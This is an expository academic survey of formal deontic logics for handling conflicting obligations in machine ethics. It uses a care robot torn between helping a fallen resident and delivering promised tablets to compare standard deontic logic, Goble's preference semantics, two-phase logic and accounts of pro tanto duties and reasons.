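# Formal logics of conflicting obligations in machine ethics

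## The problem of clashing duties and the terms needed to state it

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Machine ethics is the study of how to build artificial agents that take moral considerations into account when they act. Both fields deal with conflicts of obligation, in which an agent has two duties and can fulfil only one. A logic meant to guide an agent through such a conflict has to determine what the agent should do and what becomes of the unfulfilled duty.

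A small example shows most of the difficulties. A care robot in a nursing home has promised to bring a resident, Ada, her tablets by noon. Shortly before noon, another resident, Ben, falls. The robot cannot both help Ben and reach Ada in time. The duty to help Ben ranks above (is stronger than) the duty to deliver the tablets. Two other duties rank below both of these and equal to each other: the robot must keep the medicine cabinet locked, and it must tell Ada if it does not deliver her tablets.

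| Norm | Short form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| If someone has fallen, help | fallen → help | 1 (strongest) |
| If the robot has promised tablets, deliver them | promised → deliver | 2 |
| Keep the medicine cabinet locked | ⊤ → lock | 3 |
| If the robot does not deliver, tell Ada | ¬deliver → tell | 3 |

The arrow means "if this holds, then the robot ought to do that", ¬ means "not", and ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds. Five questions about the case show how the logics researchers have proposed differ.

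1. What should the robot do?
2. Does the unrelated duty to lock the cabinet survive the conflict?
3. Is there any trace of the duty to deliver?
4. Ought the robot to tell Ada?
5. Does the duty to deliver return if a nurse reaches Ben first?

The natural answers are "help Ben" to one question and "yes" to the other four. Any system that respects the ranking sends the robot to Ben, but the four "yes" answers are harder to get. Some methods, for instance, resolve a clash by discarding every norm at or below the level where it arises, so the robot leaves the cabinet open just because Ben fell.

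### Why write the duties down

A designer can aim for moral behaviour without specifying any duties, for example by giving the agent a quantity to maximise. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, describe search-and-rescue agents on a grid. A user orders the agent to rescue John, and on the way the agent comes across Sheila. The version that reasons by utility alone scores each state by the victims rescued, carried and dead, then subtracts for hazard and time. It detours to help Sheila and misses John's deadline. The scoring formula has no term for the order to rescue John, so he counts no more than a victim the user never mentioned. To protect the commitment, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues add a separate check that a detour leaves the assigned rescue feasible.

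Agents can also learn norms through interaction instead of relying solely on predefined logical rules. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a paper on how language models judge norms, cites reinforcement learning as a way to do this. It also notes that reasoning agents increasingly use language models for normative judgement.

Researchers who prefer explicit rules want people to be able to inspect them. Someone can read a stored norm before the robot goes on duty. If Ada complains, they can trace the missed delivery to the norm that took priority, and change that norm or its rank without changing the others. Where two norms clash and no ranking resolves it, the system can report the clash so that people can revise the norms.

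Explicitness also helps with the theory. *Reasons as Defaults*, a book by the philosopher John Horty, derives oughts from ranked rules. In a review of the book, Thomason recalls that Horty found cases in which David Brink's rival account fails to produce the conclusions Brink wanted. Thomason thinks the failure would have been nearly impossible to spot without formal models of both views to compare.

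*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) grants that deontic systems are highly expressive, but objects that their only verdicts are permitted, forbidden or obligatory. It proposes a numerical degree of compliance that a continuous controller can use. The objection has limited force for the care robot because, although its speed towards Ben is a matter of degree, the choice between going to him and going to Ada is not.

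### Ross's distinction

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, discussed a similar case. A man has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but can prevent a serious accident only by breaking the appointment. Ross thought he would be justified in breaking it, and rejected two simple theories. Kant held that the duty to keep promises has no exceptions, even to relieve distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce good, so a promise has no weight of its own. Against Moore, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom he had promised nothing. Ross did not think the extra unit made the second act his duty. On his own account, the man in the first case has two *prima facie* duties. An act is a *prima facie* duty because it is of a certain kind,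 such as keeping a promise, and it would be a "duty proper" if it were not also of another morally significant kind. Whether it is a duty proper depends on its whole nature.

Ross apologised for the term "prima facie duty", because the Latin suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant an objective fact about the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists several later readings, including that a prima facie duty is a moral reason for or against an act. The term "pro tanto obligation" avoids the misleading suggestion and means a duty that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other duties. Ross's duty proper corresponds to the all-things-considered obligation, which is what the agent ought to do given every relevant duty.

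Part of Ross's view is hard to formalise, because he denied that a verdict about a particular act follows logically from the general principles of duty. He wrote that promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, but that benevolence takes priority when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, and that nobody can be certain of having judged this correctly. So in the care-robot case, a logic needs the ranking of help above delivery as an input and can only work out what follows from it. Somebody has judged that a fall matters more than a noon delivery, and might have judged otherwise if Ada's tablets could not wait and Ben had merely slid back into his chair.

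### Obligations, conditions and priorities

Logicians write O*p* for "*p* is obligatory", P*p* for "*p* is permitted" and F*p* for "*p* is forbidden". Each notion can define the others, since F*p* is equivalent to O¬*p*, and P*p* to ¬O¬*p*. In their chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara report that fourteenth-century philosophers already used these equivalences. In another chapter, Sven Ove Hansson defines O*a* and O*b* as conflicting when *a* and *b* cannot both hold. O(deliver) and O(help) conflict in this sense, and the axioms of standard deontic logic do not allow such a pair.

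Most norms apply only under some condition. O(deliver | promised) means "the robot ought to deliver, given that it has promised". Hansson warns that statements of this form are ambiguous, because they can express a standing rule or describe what is obligatory or permitted in a particular situation, and different logical laws apply to each. In his example, Xiu-xiu has a blue shirt and may read classified documents. It is acceptable, if odd, to describe her situation by saying that if she has a blue shirt then she may read the documents, but nobody would infer a rule connecting shirts with documents.

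The entries in the care robot's table are rules. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, represent every norm as a rule of the form "IF conditions THEN conclusion". The stored set of these rules is the norm base. A system applies the norm base to a given set of facts to derive obligations, which are distinct from the rules and change as the facts change.

They can also shrink, which classical logic does not allow. In classical logic a conclusion stands however many premises one adds. But before Ben falls, the robot ought all things considered to deliver, and after he falls it no longer ought to, though every earlier premise is still true:

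promised |~ O(deliver), but not: promised, fallen |~ O(deliver)

The sign |~ means that the conclusion follows from the facts and the norm base unless something defeats it. A logic is nonmonotonic if new information can remove earlier conclusions. A default is a rule, such as "promised → deliver", that leads from a premise to a conclusion unless something defeats it.

What defeats it here is a stronger norm. A priority ordering ranks norms so that a system can settle conflicts between them:

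(fallen → help) > (promised → deliver)

An ordering does not require measuring moral weight. Van der Torre and Tan, in *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations*, assign whole numbers to obligations, but they treat the numbers as positions on a scale and never add them up. Where several obligations favour one outcome over another, only the strongest determines the ranking. Breaking ten promises therefore counts as no worse than breaking the most serious one, which is a limitation if one thinks that small duties accumulate.

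Writing exceptions into a rule, as in promised ∧ ¬fallen → deliver, avoids the need for priorities, but the exceptions then need their own exceptions, and so on. Hansson quotes a proposal of this kind by Al-Hibri, who treats an actual obligation as one conditional on all the morally significant circumstances. He answers with an example in which he has promised to meet his six-year-old nephew at a railway station. On the way he finds an accident victim who needs mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, and this overrides the promise. He then recognises the victim as someone with a deadly blood-borne disease. The victim is bleeding from the mouth and Hansson has a sore lip, so he may hold back. If he can do nothing else for the victim, he is again obliged to meet his nephew. A rule about keeping promises would also have to contain stipulations about murder and the prevention of wars.

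Another problem is that, under the rewritten rule, the robot has no duty to deliver Ada's tablets once Ben has fallen, not even an outweighed one. It would still have to tell Ada that her tablets are not coming, but it would not be reporting an unmet duty.

### Three places where a defeated duty can survive

The first place is the norm base, which still contains the rule "promised → deliver" after Ben's fall, so the duty can come back. If a nurse reaches Ben first, the robot no longer has to help him, and the old rule can yield O(deliver) again. Logicians call this reinstatement. For van der Torre and Tan, a prima facie duty becomes a duty proper again when the duties that overrode it are themselves overridden, or when the agent violates them. But a stored rule does not guarantee that the duty will return. They cite cottage regulations under which there should be no fence, but if there is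 a dog, there should be a white fence. If there is a dog and a white fence is impossible, it does not follow that there should be no fence.

A defeated duty can also survive among the derived conclusions. One system may output only O(help) and O(lock), while another may add that the robot still has a pro tanto obligation to deliver, although it ought not to act on it. Van der Torre and Tan argue for keeping the defeated duty with the case of someone who has promised to go to a birthday party but has to save a child from drowning. The obligation to go to the party remains in force as a prima facie obligation, so even saving the child falls short of the ideal. They contrast this with obligations that hold only "normally", which exceptional circumstances can cancel completely. When one duty outweighs another, both apply and one is stronger, whereas an exception suspends a general rule that was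 never meant for the case.

Finally, an agent may acquire new duties because it did not fulfil the lost one. These are residual obligations, such as the duty to tell Ada. Ross observed that people who rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress still recognise the duty to keep it, feel compunction, and accept that they must make it up to the person they let down. It is hard to ask a robot to feel compunction, but a duty to inform or compensate someone is easy to state as a norm.

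This last duty also makes the example a harder test than a plain clash of two norms, because the outcome of the clash between Ada's claim and Ben's triggers it. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025) note in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* that logicians have developed many mechanisms for resolving conflicts in recent decades, but that most of the resulting systems do not model how different types of conflict interact.

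A system can do well in one of the three places and badly in another. Suppose a program keeps all four norms on file and outputs O(help), O(lock) and O(tell). Ada gets her message, but the output does not show that the robot owed her a delivery. The message does not show it either, because the norm behind it depends only on the tablets not arriving and would apply equally if the robot had promised nothing. A second program might list the pro tanto duty to deliver beside O(help) but contain no norm about telling anyone. Its conclusions would record the duty correctly, but Ada would still be waiting at noon without knowing why.

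## Why standard deontic logic breaks down when duties conflict

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the usual benchmark for logics of obligation. It adds an obligation operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic and treats obligation as a kind of necessity. Lou Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003) gives SDL three principles beyond the ordinary laws.

| Name | Principle | In words |
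|---|---|---|
| K | O(A → B) → (OA → OB) | If it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to hold, then B ought to hold |
| D | OA → ¬O¬A | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| RN | If A is a theorem, so is OA | Every logical truth is obligatory |

RN looks odd, but most logicians accept it as a harmless technical convenience. Two consequences of the principles matter more for conflicts:

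- **Joining:** if OA and OB, then O(A ∧ B).
- **Weakening:** if A entails B, then OA entails OB.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. OA is true when A holds in every ideal world. If the robot delivers in every ideal world and locks the cabinet in every ideal world, then it does both in every ideal world, so joining is valid. Weakening is valid for a similar reason. Axiom D amounts to assuming that at least one world is ideal. If none were, OA and O¬A would both be trivially true.

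### Two routes to a contradiction

After Ben's fall, three statements describe the care robot's position. The sign ◇ means "it is possible that".

1. O(deliver)
2. O(help)
3. ¬◇(deliver ∧ help)

The third is a fact about time and distance, not a truth of logic, and SDL has no symbol for it. One therefore has to add ◇ and its counterpart □ ("necessarily"), and extend weakening to cover practical necessity: if A makes B unavoidable, then OA entails OB. In his chapter of the handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, Goble sets out two arguments that such a conflict is impossible. Applied to the robot, one of them runs:

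- O(deliver ∧ help), from 1 and 2 by joining.
- ◇(deliver ∧ help), because what ought to be done can be done.
- This contradicts 3.

The other argument uses neither joining nor the principle that "ought" implies "can":

- □(help → ¬deliver), from 3.
- O(¬deliver), from 2 by weakening.
- ¬O(¬deliver), from 1 by axiom D.
- The last two lines contradict each other.

Blocking only one argument therefore doesn't prevent the contradiction. But the second argument works only for pairs of duties. If the robot had three errands and time for any two but not all three, deriving a contradiction would also require joining separate duties into one.

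Standard deontic logic fails here because its possible-worlds interpretation requires an ideal world in which the robot both reaches Ada by noon and helps Ben, and no such world exists.

### Dropping axiom D

Since D rules out conflicts directly, the obvious remedy is to drop it. E. J. Lemmon suggested in 1962 that logicians give up the principle that "ought" implies "can" while keeping joining and weakening. Goble's handbook chapter points out that D has to go too, because joining and weakening make the two principles equivalent. The robot can then have conflicting duties without contradiction, but it soon has many more:

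1. O(deliver), given.
2. O(¬deliver), from O(help) by weakening.
3. O(deliver ∧ ¬deliver), from 1 and 2 by joining.
4. O(B) for any B, by weakening, because a contradiction entails everything.

When duties conflict, standard deontic logic implies that any B is obligatory, where B could be "leave Ben on the floor" or "empty the medicine cabinet into the corridor". Logicians call this deontic explosion. Removing axiom D, which guarantees at least one ideal world, does not prevent it. If there are no ideal worlds, every statement is trivially true in all of them and therefore obligatory.

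The derivation depends on joining, weakening and the classical rule that a contradiction entails everything. Some logicians revise the classical rule, and others keep SDL but use separate operators for two kinds of ought. Most of the proposals below change joining or weakening.

### Giving up joining

Bernard Williams proposed in 1965 that a person may be obliged to do A and obliged to do B without being obliged to do both. Dropping joining and D but keeping weakening gives a logic that Goble calls P. P still needs the principle that nothing impossible is obligatory, which it contains, because with weakening a single impossible duty would make everything obligatory.

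To interpret P, Goble replaces the ideal worlds with a comparison of worlds as better or worse:

OA is true if and only if A holds in some world and in every world at least as good as that one.

There doesn't have to be a perfect world, or even a best one. Three worlds are enough to model the robot's choice. In one it helps Ben, in another it delivers the tablets, and in the third it does neither. If doing neither is worst, the robot's obligations depend on how helping Ben compares with delivering the tablets.

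| Comparison of the two better worlds | O(help) | O(deliver) | O(help ∨ deliver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is as good as the other | true | true | true |
| Helping is better | true | false | true |
| They are equally good | false | false | true |

In the row where neither world is as good as the other, the only world at least as good as the helping world is that world itself. The robot helps in it, so O(help) is true. O(deliver) is true for the same reason. The robot does not deliver in the helping world, so O(¬deliver) is also true. O(deliver ∧ help) is false because there is no world where the robot does both, so the conflict does not lead to explosion.

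Duties can conflict only if some worlds cannot be compared. Goble proved that if a ranking must be reflexive (each world is as good as itself), transitive and connected (any two worlds are comparable), the valid formulas are exactly those of SDL. Without these conditions, they are exactly those of P. Requiring every set of worlds to have best members does not change the theorems of either logic.

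This account does not fit the care robot's norms well, because helping Ben is the stronger duty. If the designer represents this by ranking the world where the robot helps Ben as better, O(deliver) becomes false, which removes both the conflict and the duty to Ada. To keep both duties, the designer has to treat the two outcomes as incomparable, which leaves out the fact that the duty to Ben is stronger.

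The same happens in DP, Goble's version of the logic for conditional obligations. In DP, O(B | A) is true if there is a world where A and B both hold, and B holds in every A-world at least as good. Suppose that in the best worlds where the robot has made its promise, nobody falls and Ada gets her tablets. Then O(deliver | promised) is true. O(deliver | promised ∧ fallen) depends only on worlds where someone has fallen, and it is false if helping is better in those worlds. DP therefore reflects the change in what the robot ought to do when Ben falls, without anyone writing an exception into the promise. But the duty to deliver can still hold after the fall only if, again, the outcomes are incomparable.

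Using several rankings of worlds can avoid the difficulty. One ranking might order worlds by promises kept and another by people helped, and an act is obligatory if it meets Goble's condition on at least one of them. Both duties then hold even if each ranking compares every pair of worlds. Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (2004) develops models of this kind and also ranks the standards themselves. That ranking is an addition to P, which doesn't represent which standard matters more.

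P also has a more basic weakness. From O(help) and O(lock) it does not follow that the robot ought to help Ben and keep the cabinet locked, although those duties do not conflict. John Horty's standard example of the problem concerns a man whom Goble calls Smith. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and his conscience forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service:

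- O(fight ∨ serve)
- O(¬fight)
- Therefore O(serve)

The natural proof joins the premises into O((fight ∨ serve) ∧ ¬fight) and weakens this to O(serve), so the conclusion does not follow in P. Separate operators for legal and religious duties would not help either, because neither the law nor Smith's conscience requires alternative service by itself.

### Joining only what is consistent

Horty was following up a worry raised by Bas van Fraassen, who credited it to Robert Stalnaker. Van Fraassen's 1973 paper *Values and the Heart's Command* contains an early system very close to P, and Goble notes that van Fraassen backed away from it because it was too weak. In *Detachment in Normative Systems*, Parent and van der Torre (2017) describe the compromise he suggested, which is to infer O(A ∧ B) from OA and OB only if A ∧ B is consistent. For the robot, "consistent" has to mean "jointly possible",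 because delivering and helping is not a logical contradiction.

This restriction prevents O(deliver) and O(help) from being combined, but allows O(help) and O(lock) to be. It also gives the right result in Smith's case, because he can satisfy both premises by performing alternative service. Parent and van der Torre use an example of the same form, in which a duty to honour one's father or mother and a duty not to honour one's mother together yield a duty to honour one's father.

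Unfortunately, restricted joining still leads to explosion if weakening stays as it was. Let *p* be any proposition over which there is a conflict, and let *q* be something unrelated:

1. O(*p*), given.
2. O(*p* ∨ *q*), from 1 by weakening.
3. O(¬*p*), given.
4. O(¬*p* ∧ *q*), from 2 and 3 by restricted joining, because (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ ¬*p* is consistent and equivalent to ¬*p* ∧ *q*.
5. O(*q*), from 4 by weakening.

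The robot has a duty to deliver the tablets (*p*), so it has a duty to deliver them or open the medicine cabinet (*p* or *q*). Because of Ben, it also has a duty not to deliver them (not *p*). The last two duties together imply that it ought to open the cabinet (*q*). The consistency check doesn't block this inference, because no step combines incompatible obligations.

Parent and van der Torre examine another inference that looks safer but can produce an unrelated obligation. Suppose the robot has one instruction to deliver the tablets and greet Ada, and another not to deliver them and to record the time. Greeting Ada and recording the time are compatible, so the inference yields an obligation to do both. But "deliver" is logically equivalent to "deliver, and either deliver or open the cabinet", and "do not deliver" is equivalent to "do not deliver, and either do not deliver or open the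 cabinet". A logic that treats equivalent statements alike must allow the same inference from the second halves of these longer versions. Together, those halves are equivalent to "open the cabinet", so the logic implies that the robot ought to open it.

### Restricting weakening

If weakening is the problem, one could drop it and keep joining. O(deliver) and O(¬deliver) would then yield O(deliver ∧ ¬deliver), but nothing further would follow from that. Parent and van der Torre see a case for allowing this formula as an explicit sign that the agent faces a dilemma, though it makes something impossible obligatory.

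Dropping weakening also blocks many ordinary inferences. In an example from Goble's handbook chapter, Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song at a party. It should follow that he ought to tell a joke, but without weakening it does not. The inference in Smith's case fails again, because joining gives "do not fight, and perform alternative service", and without weakening we cannot derive "perform alternative service" on its own.

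One compromise is to allow weakening only from consistent obligations. This handles Smith and Jones but does not prevent explosion, because O(deliver) is consistent by itself and one can still weaken it to O(deliver ∨ open).

Goble proposed a different restriction, under which one may weaken OA only if O¬A does not also hold. Suppose nothing counts against helping Ben. Then O(help) still yields O(¬deliver), a duty against delivering. One may therefore no longer weaken O(deliver) to O(deliver ∨ open), and the derivation above stops at its second step. A drawback is that if the robot ought to bring Ada her tablets and a glass of water, and another duty counts against this, one cannot infer that it ought to bring the tablets.

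Some odd conclusions also remain. O(help) is uncontested, so it can be weakened to O(¬deliver ∨ open). If the logic keeps even restricted joining, this combines with O(deliver) to give O(deliver ∧ open). The robot then has a duty to deliver the tablets and open the cabinet, but no separate duty to open the cabinet. Goble's paper *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) claimed that its logic met all three of his criteria of adequacy, where earlier proposals had failed. By the time of the handbook, he was less optimistic about systems with this restriction.

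Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte return to joining obligations. Their logic builds on an extension of P and lets obligations combine "as much as possible". It is an adaptive logic, so it allows certain inferences unless the premises give a specific reason to suspect them. If the obligations are consistent, the results match those of SDL. If they are not, the logic yields more conclusions than the extension of P does. Its drawback is that, unlike SDL, it is nonmonotonic.

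### Obligations or imperatives?

Smith's argument and the explosion argument both infer O(B) from O(A ∨ B) and O(¬A). They differ in where O(A ∨ B) comes from. The law requires Smith to fight or serve, whereas the robot's duty to deliver the tablets or open the cabinet comes only from weakening O(deliver).

*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* quotes van Fraassen, who asked whether "the logic of the ought-statements alone" could capture the right restriction on joining obligations, or whether the language also had to refer to the imperatives behind them. An imperative here is an instruction from which obligations follow, much like an entry in the robot's norm base.

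Suppose the nursing home adds an instruction to deliver Ada's tablets or phone the nurses' desk. When Ben falls, the robot has to leave the tablets undelivered to help him, so it ought to phone the desk. Without the new instruction, it has no duty to phone. Yet O(deliver ∨ phone) is true either way, because it follows from O(deliver) by weakening. So someone who knows that O(deliver), O(¬deliver) and O(deliver ∨ phone) are true cannot tell whether the robot ought to phone without also knowing which instructions it was given.

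*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* keeps track of this by requiring that any joining of obligations come before any weakening. This allows Smith's argument and blocks the explosion. A more direct method is to store the imperatives and say that A is obligatory if some set of them that the agent can carry out together makes A necessary. For the original care robot, "help" and "lock" form one such set, and "deliver" and "lock" form another. The robot therefore ought to help Ben, ought to deliver the tablets and ought to lock the cabinet. No set requires it to open the cabinet. If one adds the instruction about phoning, the robot can carry it out together with "help", and the two require a phone call.

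This is a good reason to answer van Fraassen by representing the imperatives, and Horty later reconstructed van Fraassen's approach using defaults. But the robot still has no basis for choosing between its duties. The set with "help" and the set with "deliver" have equal standing, so both duties appear among the conclusions. P doesn't solve this problem either. Both duties can hold in P, but if we rank the worlds so that helping takes priority, the duty to deliver no longer holds.

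Goble distinguishes resolvable conflicts, in which one duty has priority, from irresolvable ones, and he holds that even in a resolvable conflict the agent ought, in the relevant sense, to do each of the competing acts. The conflict between the duties to Ben and Ada is resolvable because the norm base ranks helping above delivering. A robot using P or the unranked imperatives would correctly conclude that it has a duty to each of them, but it could not infer from those conclusions that it should go to Ben first.

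## Two kinds of ought: pro tanto and all things considered

The robot can have a duty to Ada and still go to Ben if "ought" has two meanings. "The robot ought to deliver the tablets" is true if it means that the promise counts in favour of delivering, and false if it means that delivering is the thing to do now that Ben is on the floor. Several logicians mark the difference with two operators. Let PT(*p*) mean that there is a pro tanto obligation to bring about *p*, and let O(*p*) from now on mean only that *p* is obligatory all things considered. After the fall, four statements hold together without contradiction:

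PT(help), PT(deliver), O(help), ¬O(deliver)

### Which laws each operator obeys

| Law | PT | O |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: *p* and ¬*p* are not both obligatory | fails | holds |
| Joining, if both acts are possible together | holds only for basic duties | holds |
| Weakening | holds only if derived duties count | holds |
| Detachment: from "if *c*, then *p* ought to be done" and *c*, infer that *p* ought to be done | holds | holds only if nothing defeats it |

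O is the all-things-considered ought, the result of weighing the duties against each other. Someone who concludes that two incompatible acts are both required has not finished weighing. If the duties are equally strong, a common answer is that the agent ought to do one or the other. Nair, in *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s*, follows Horty in crediting this answer to Alan Donagan (1984). Joining and weakening are safe for O because the explosion starts only from a conflict, and O-obligations do not conflict.

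Pro tanto obligations often conflict, so PT cannot obey the consistency law. Nor can it allow joining and weakening in unrestricted order, even if one joins only acts that are possible together. A common solution is to separate basic duties, which come directly from a norm whose condition holds, from derived duties, which follow from basic ones by logic. The robot's duty to deliver is basic, while a duty to deliver or sound the fire alarm would be derived from it by weakening. One may join basic duties and then weaken the result, but not join a duty that has already been weakened.

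Not every logic of prima facie duties tolerates conflict. In the update logic of van der Torre and Tan, unconditional duties to do *p* and to do ¬*p* together imply every sentence of the language. This does not happen when one duty is more specific than the other, as when a general ban on speeding conflicts with a duty to speed in order to prevent a disaster.

Detachment works differently for the two operators because a new fact can add a stronger duty without removing the old one. Given the norm "promised → deliver" and the promise, PT(deliver) follows whatever happens to Ben, but O(deliver) follows only until he falls. Under the norm "¬deliver → tell", PT(tell) follows once noon has passed without tablets, because ¬deliver is then a fact. For Ada to be told earlier, the logic must also allow detachment from an obligation, so that O(¬deliver) is enough to trigger the norm.

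### The bridge principle

A bridge principle connects the operators:

If PT(*p*), and no stronger pro tanto obligation conflicts with *p*, then O(*p*).

Van der Torre and Tan read Ross as saying that a prima facie duty is a duty proper when no other prima facie duty overrides it. This principle requires a ranking, and Goble points out that some kinds of norm have one and others may not. Lawyers rank statutes by date or by the authority that made them, but priorities apply less to the rules of games.

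The care robot's duties are ranked. Nothing outranks the duty to help, so O(help) follows. The duty to deliver conflicts with it and is weaker, so O(deliver) does not follow, although PT(deliver) still holds. Locking the cabinet conflicts with neither duty, so O(lock) follows, as does O(tell) once its condition holds. If a nurse reaches Ben first, PT(help) no longer holds and O(deliver) holds again. These are the natural answers to all five questions.

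The principle gives wrong results, however, for derived duties. Suppose PT(deliver) weakens to PT(deliver ∨ alarm), where "alarm" means sounding the fire alarm. The robot can both help Ben and sound the alarm, so no stronger duty conflicts with this disjunction, and the bridge principle gives O(deliver ∨ alarm). But O(help) implies O(¬deliver). Joining these two obligations and weakening the result, which are valid steps for O, gives O(alarm). Ties are also a problem. If Ben and another resident, Cal, fall at the same moment and the robot can reach only one, neither duty outranks the other, so the principle makes both acts obligatory.

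Nair has a definition that avoids both problems:

1. Take the basic duties and remove each one that conflicts with a stronger one.
2. From those that remain, form every largest set that the agent can carry out together.
3. O(*p*) holds if every one of these sets makes *p* unavoidable.

For Ben and Cal there are two sets, one for each rescue, so the robot ought to help one of them. PT(*p*) holds if *p* follows from at least one largest set formed from all the basic duties, before any are removed. In the original case those sets are {help, lock} and {deliver, lock}, so PT(deliver) is true. Only {help, lock} is left after the removal, so O(deliver) is false.

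The definition still has a gap, because it counts a duty as defeated even if the stronger duty has itself been defeated. Suppose a fire breaks out near Ada's room, the duty to evacuate her corridor outranks the duty to help Ben, and the robot can hand Ada her tablets as it leads her out. Evacuating defeats helping, but helping still defeats delivering, so O(deliver) does not follow even though the robot is no longer going to Ben. Nair acknowledges that his simple model, which he adapted from Horty's system, ignores reinstatement, and he says that the full version of that system can handle such cases.

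### From a general principle to a particular duty

Two 1996 papers examine the conditionals from which pro tanto duties are derived. Morreau (1996), in *Prima facie and seeming duties*, takes Ross's general principles to mean that acts with a certain feature tend to be duties proper. He formalizes them as conditionals that cover every act of a kind, such as every act of keeping a promise. A "seeming duty" is what one can infer from such a principle about a particular act. The inference is defeasible, which suits Ross's view that nobody can be certain of having judged a case correctly. On this account, delivering the tablets seems to be the robot's duty only until Ben falls, but it still tends to be a duty after that because it is still an act of keeping a promise.

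Asher and Bonevac (1996), in *Prima facie obligation*, distinguish two kinds of defeasible conditional obligation. In the kind they call epistemic, the condition is only a reasonable sign that the obligation exists, while in the constitutive kind it is a reason why the obligation exists. They compare this to the difference between saying that one thing tends to accompany another and saying that one causes the other.

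Their distinction between constitutive and epistemic conditionals affects whether a duty remains after it is defeated. "If the robot has promised tablets, deliver them" is constitutive because the promise is why the robot owes Ada a delivery. Ben's fall does not undo that promise. Suppose the nursing home adds a norm that the robot ought to go to any resident whose call light is on. This conditional is epistemic because the light is a sign that somebody needs help. If a fault switched the light on, the robot never had a duty to go and has nothing to make up for. A system that derives PT from every norm whose condition holds would still derive a duty to answer the faulty light. Detachment for PT is therefore safe only for constitutive norms.

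### Joining first, weakening afterwards

*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* also has two operators. The phase-1 operator allows obligations to be joined but not weakened, while the phase-2 operator allows them to be weakened but not joined. The only rule linking the phases is that whatever is obligatory in phase 1 is obligatory in phase 2. Both operators depend on a ranking of worlds.

- *Phase 1:* *p* is obligatory if it is possible and no world without *p* is at least as good as any of the worlds with *p*.
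- *Phase 2:* *p* is obligatory if it meets the condition of Goble's logic P, which is that *p* holds in some world and in every world at least as good.

The rules follow from these conditions. Suppose the worlds where the robot delivers are all better than the worlds where it does not. A world where it only sounds the alarm may still be no better than a world where it does neither, so "deliver or sound the alarm" need not be a phase-1 obligation. Phase 2, like P, allows weakening but not joining.

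Phase 2 tolerates conflicts, so phases 1 and 2 do not correspond to PT and O. In phase 1, one can add circumstances to a norm's condition as long as the agent can still comply. The duty to deliver given a promise thus becomes a duty to deliver given a promise and a fall, and the linking rule carries it into phase 2 without checking for stronger duties. The duty to help also enters phase 2. The robot then has two phase-2 obligations and no verdict, because the logic cannot represent that helping ranks higher.

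*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* leaves the meaning of the two phases open and offers only the metaphor of an agent who first works out which states the law prefers and then tries to bring about the best one. Its lasting contribution is the order of the steps. Nair finds the same structure in several other solutions to the problem of conflicting oughts, including those of Paul McNamara, Jörg Hansen and Horty, although they use different names for the obligations that one may combine.

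### Nair's two problems about reasons

Many moral philosophers hold that reasons explain what we ought to do, an idea that Nair traces to Ross. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, so a reason to do something is close to a pro tanto obligation. Nair argues that conflicts between reasons make this view hard to state. One of his problems has three premises:

1. Anyone who has a reason to do something also has a reason to do whatever that act involves.
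2. If there is a reason to do A and a reason to do B, and the agent can do both, then there is a reason to do both.
3. Reasons can conflict.

Premise 1 explains why a speed limit of 50 miles per hour gives drivers a reason to stay below 100. Premises 1 and 2 together explain why Smith, who must fight or serve and has a reason not to fight, has a reason to serve. But all three premises together lead to the same explosion as with oughts. If you have a reason to meet Sam for a drink and a reason not to, you have a reason to torture a kitten. Someone facing the argument about oughts can deny that oughts ever conflict, but nobody can plausibly deny that reasons do.

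The other problem is a tension between these claims:

1. Reasons can conflict.
2. Oughts cannot conflict.
3. If someone ought to do A, part of the explanation is that there is a reason to do A itself.

Mary has promised to have breakfast with Jeff downtown and with Scott at the beach. The promises are equally important, and she cannot keep both. By claim 2, she ought to meet Jeff or Scott, so by claim 3 there must be a reason to do so. The rule about involvement provides one, because meeting Jeff involves meeting one of the two.

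Sally's case is harder. She has promised to meet Tom for lunch, Jack for coffee and Ann for dinner, and has time for any two of these but not all three. She ought to keep at least two promises, so claim 3 requires a reason to keep at least two. The rule about involvement can only turn a reason to meet Tom into a reason to meet at least one of them. Getting a reason to keep a pair of promises requires combining reasons, using the same rule that led to the conclusion about the kitten.

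Nair answers both problems by separating non-derivative reasons from derivative ones and allowing only non-derivative reasons to combine. He then gives up claim 3. Sally ought to keep at least two promises because every largest set of promises she can keep contains two. She also has a derivative reason to keep at least two, but it does not explain the ought. Her three non-derivative reasons explain both the ought and the derivative reason. Whenever someone ought to do something, there is still a reason to do it, which Horty's own system does not guarantee.

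Some philosophers will reject the rule about involvement because driving at exactly 80 is a way of driving below 100, yet a limit of 50 gives nobody a reason to drive at 80. Nair replies that a reason to do something need not extend to every way of doing it. If you have promised to drive a friend to the airport, you have a reason to clear the snow off your car. You could clear it by murdering your friend and stealing his shovel, but the promise gives you no reason to do that. The reply seems right, and it also shows that a derivative reason can give an agent little guidance on how to act on it.

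### Giordani's logic of reasons

Giordani shows in *Reason-based Deontic Logic* that the explosion follows even from rules with safeguards. Under the first rule, a reason for an act is also a reason for whatever the act requires, provided the act is possible. Under the second, reasons for two acts combine into a reason for doing both, provided the acts are possible together. Both rules look harmless because they support everyday arguments such as Smith's. The safeguards block no step of the derivation, because meeting Sam is possible, and so is staying away from Sam and torturing a kitten.

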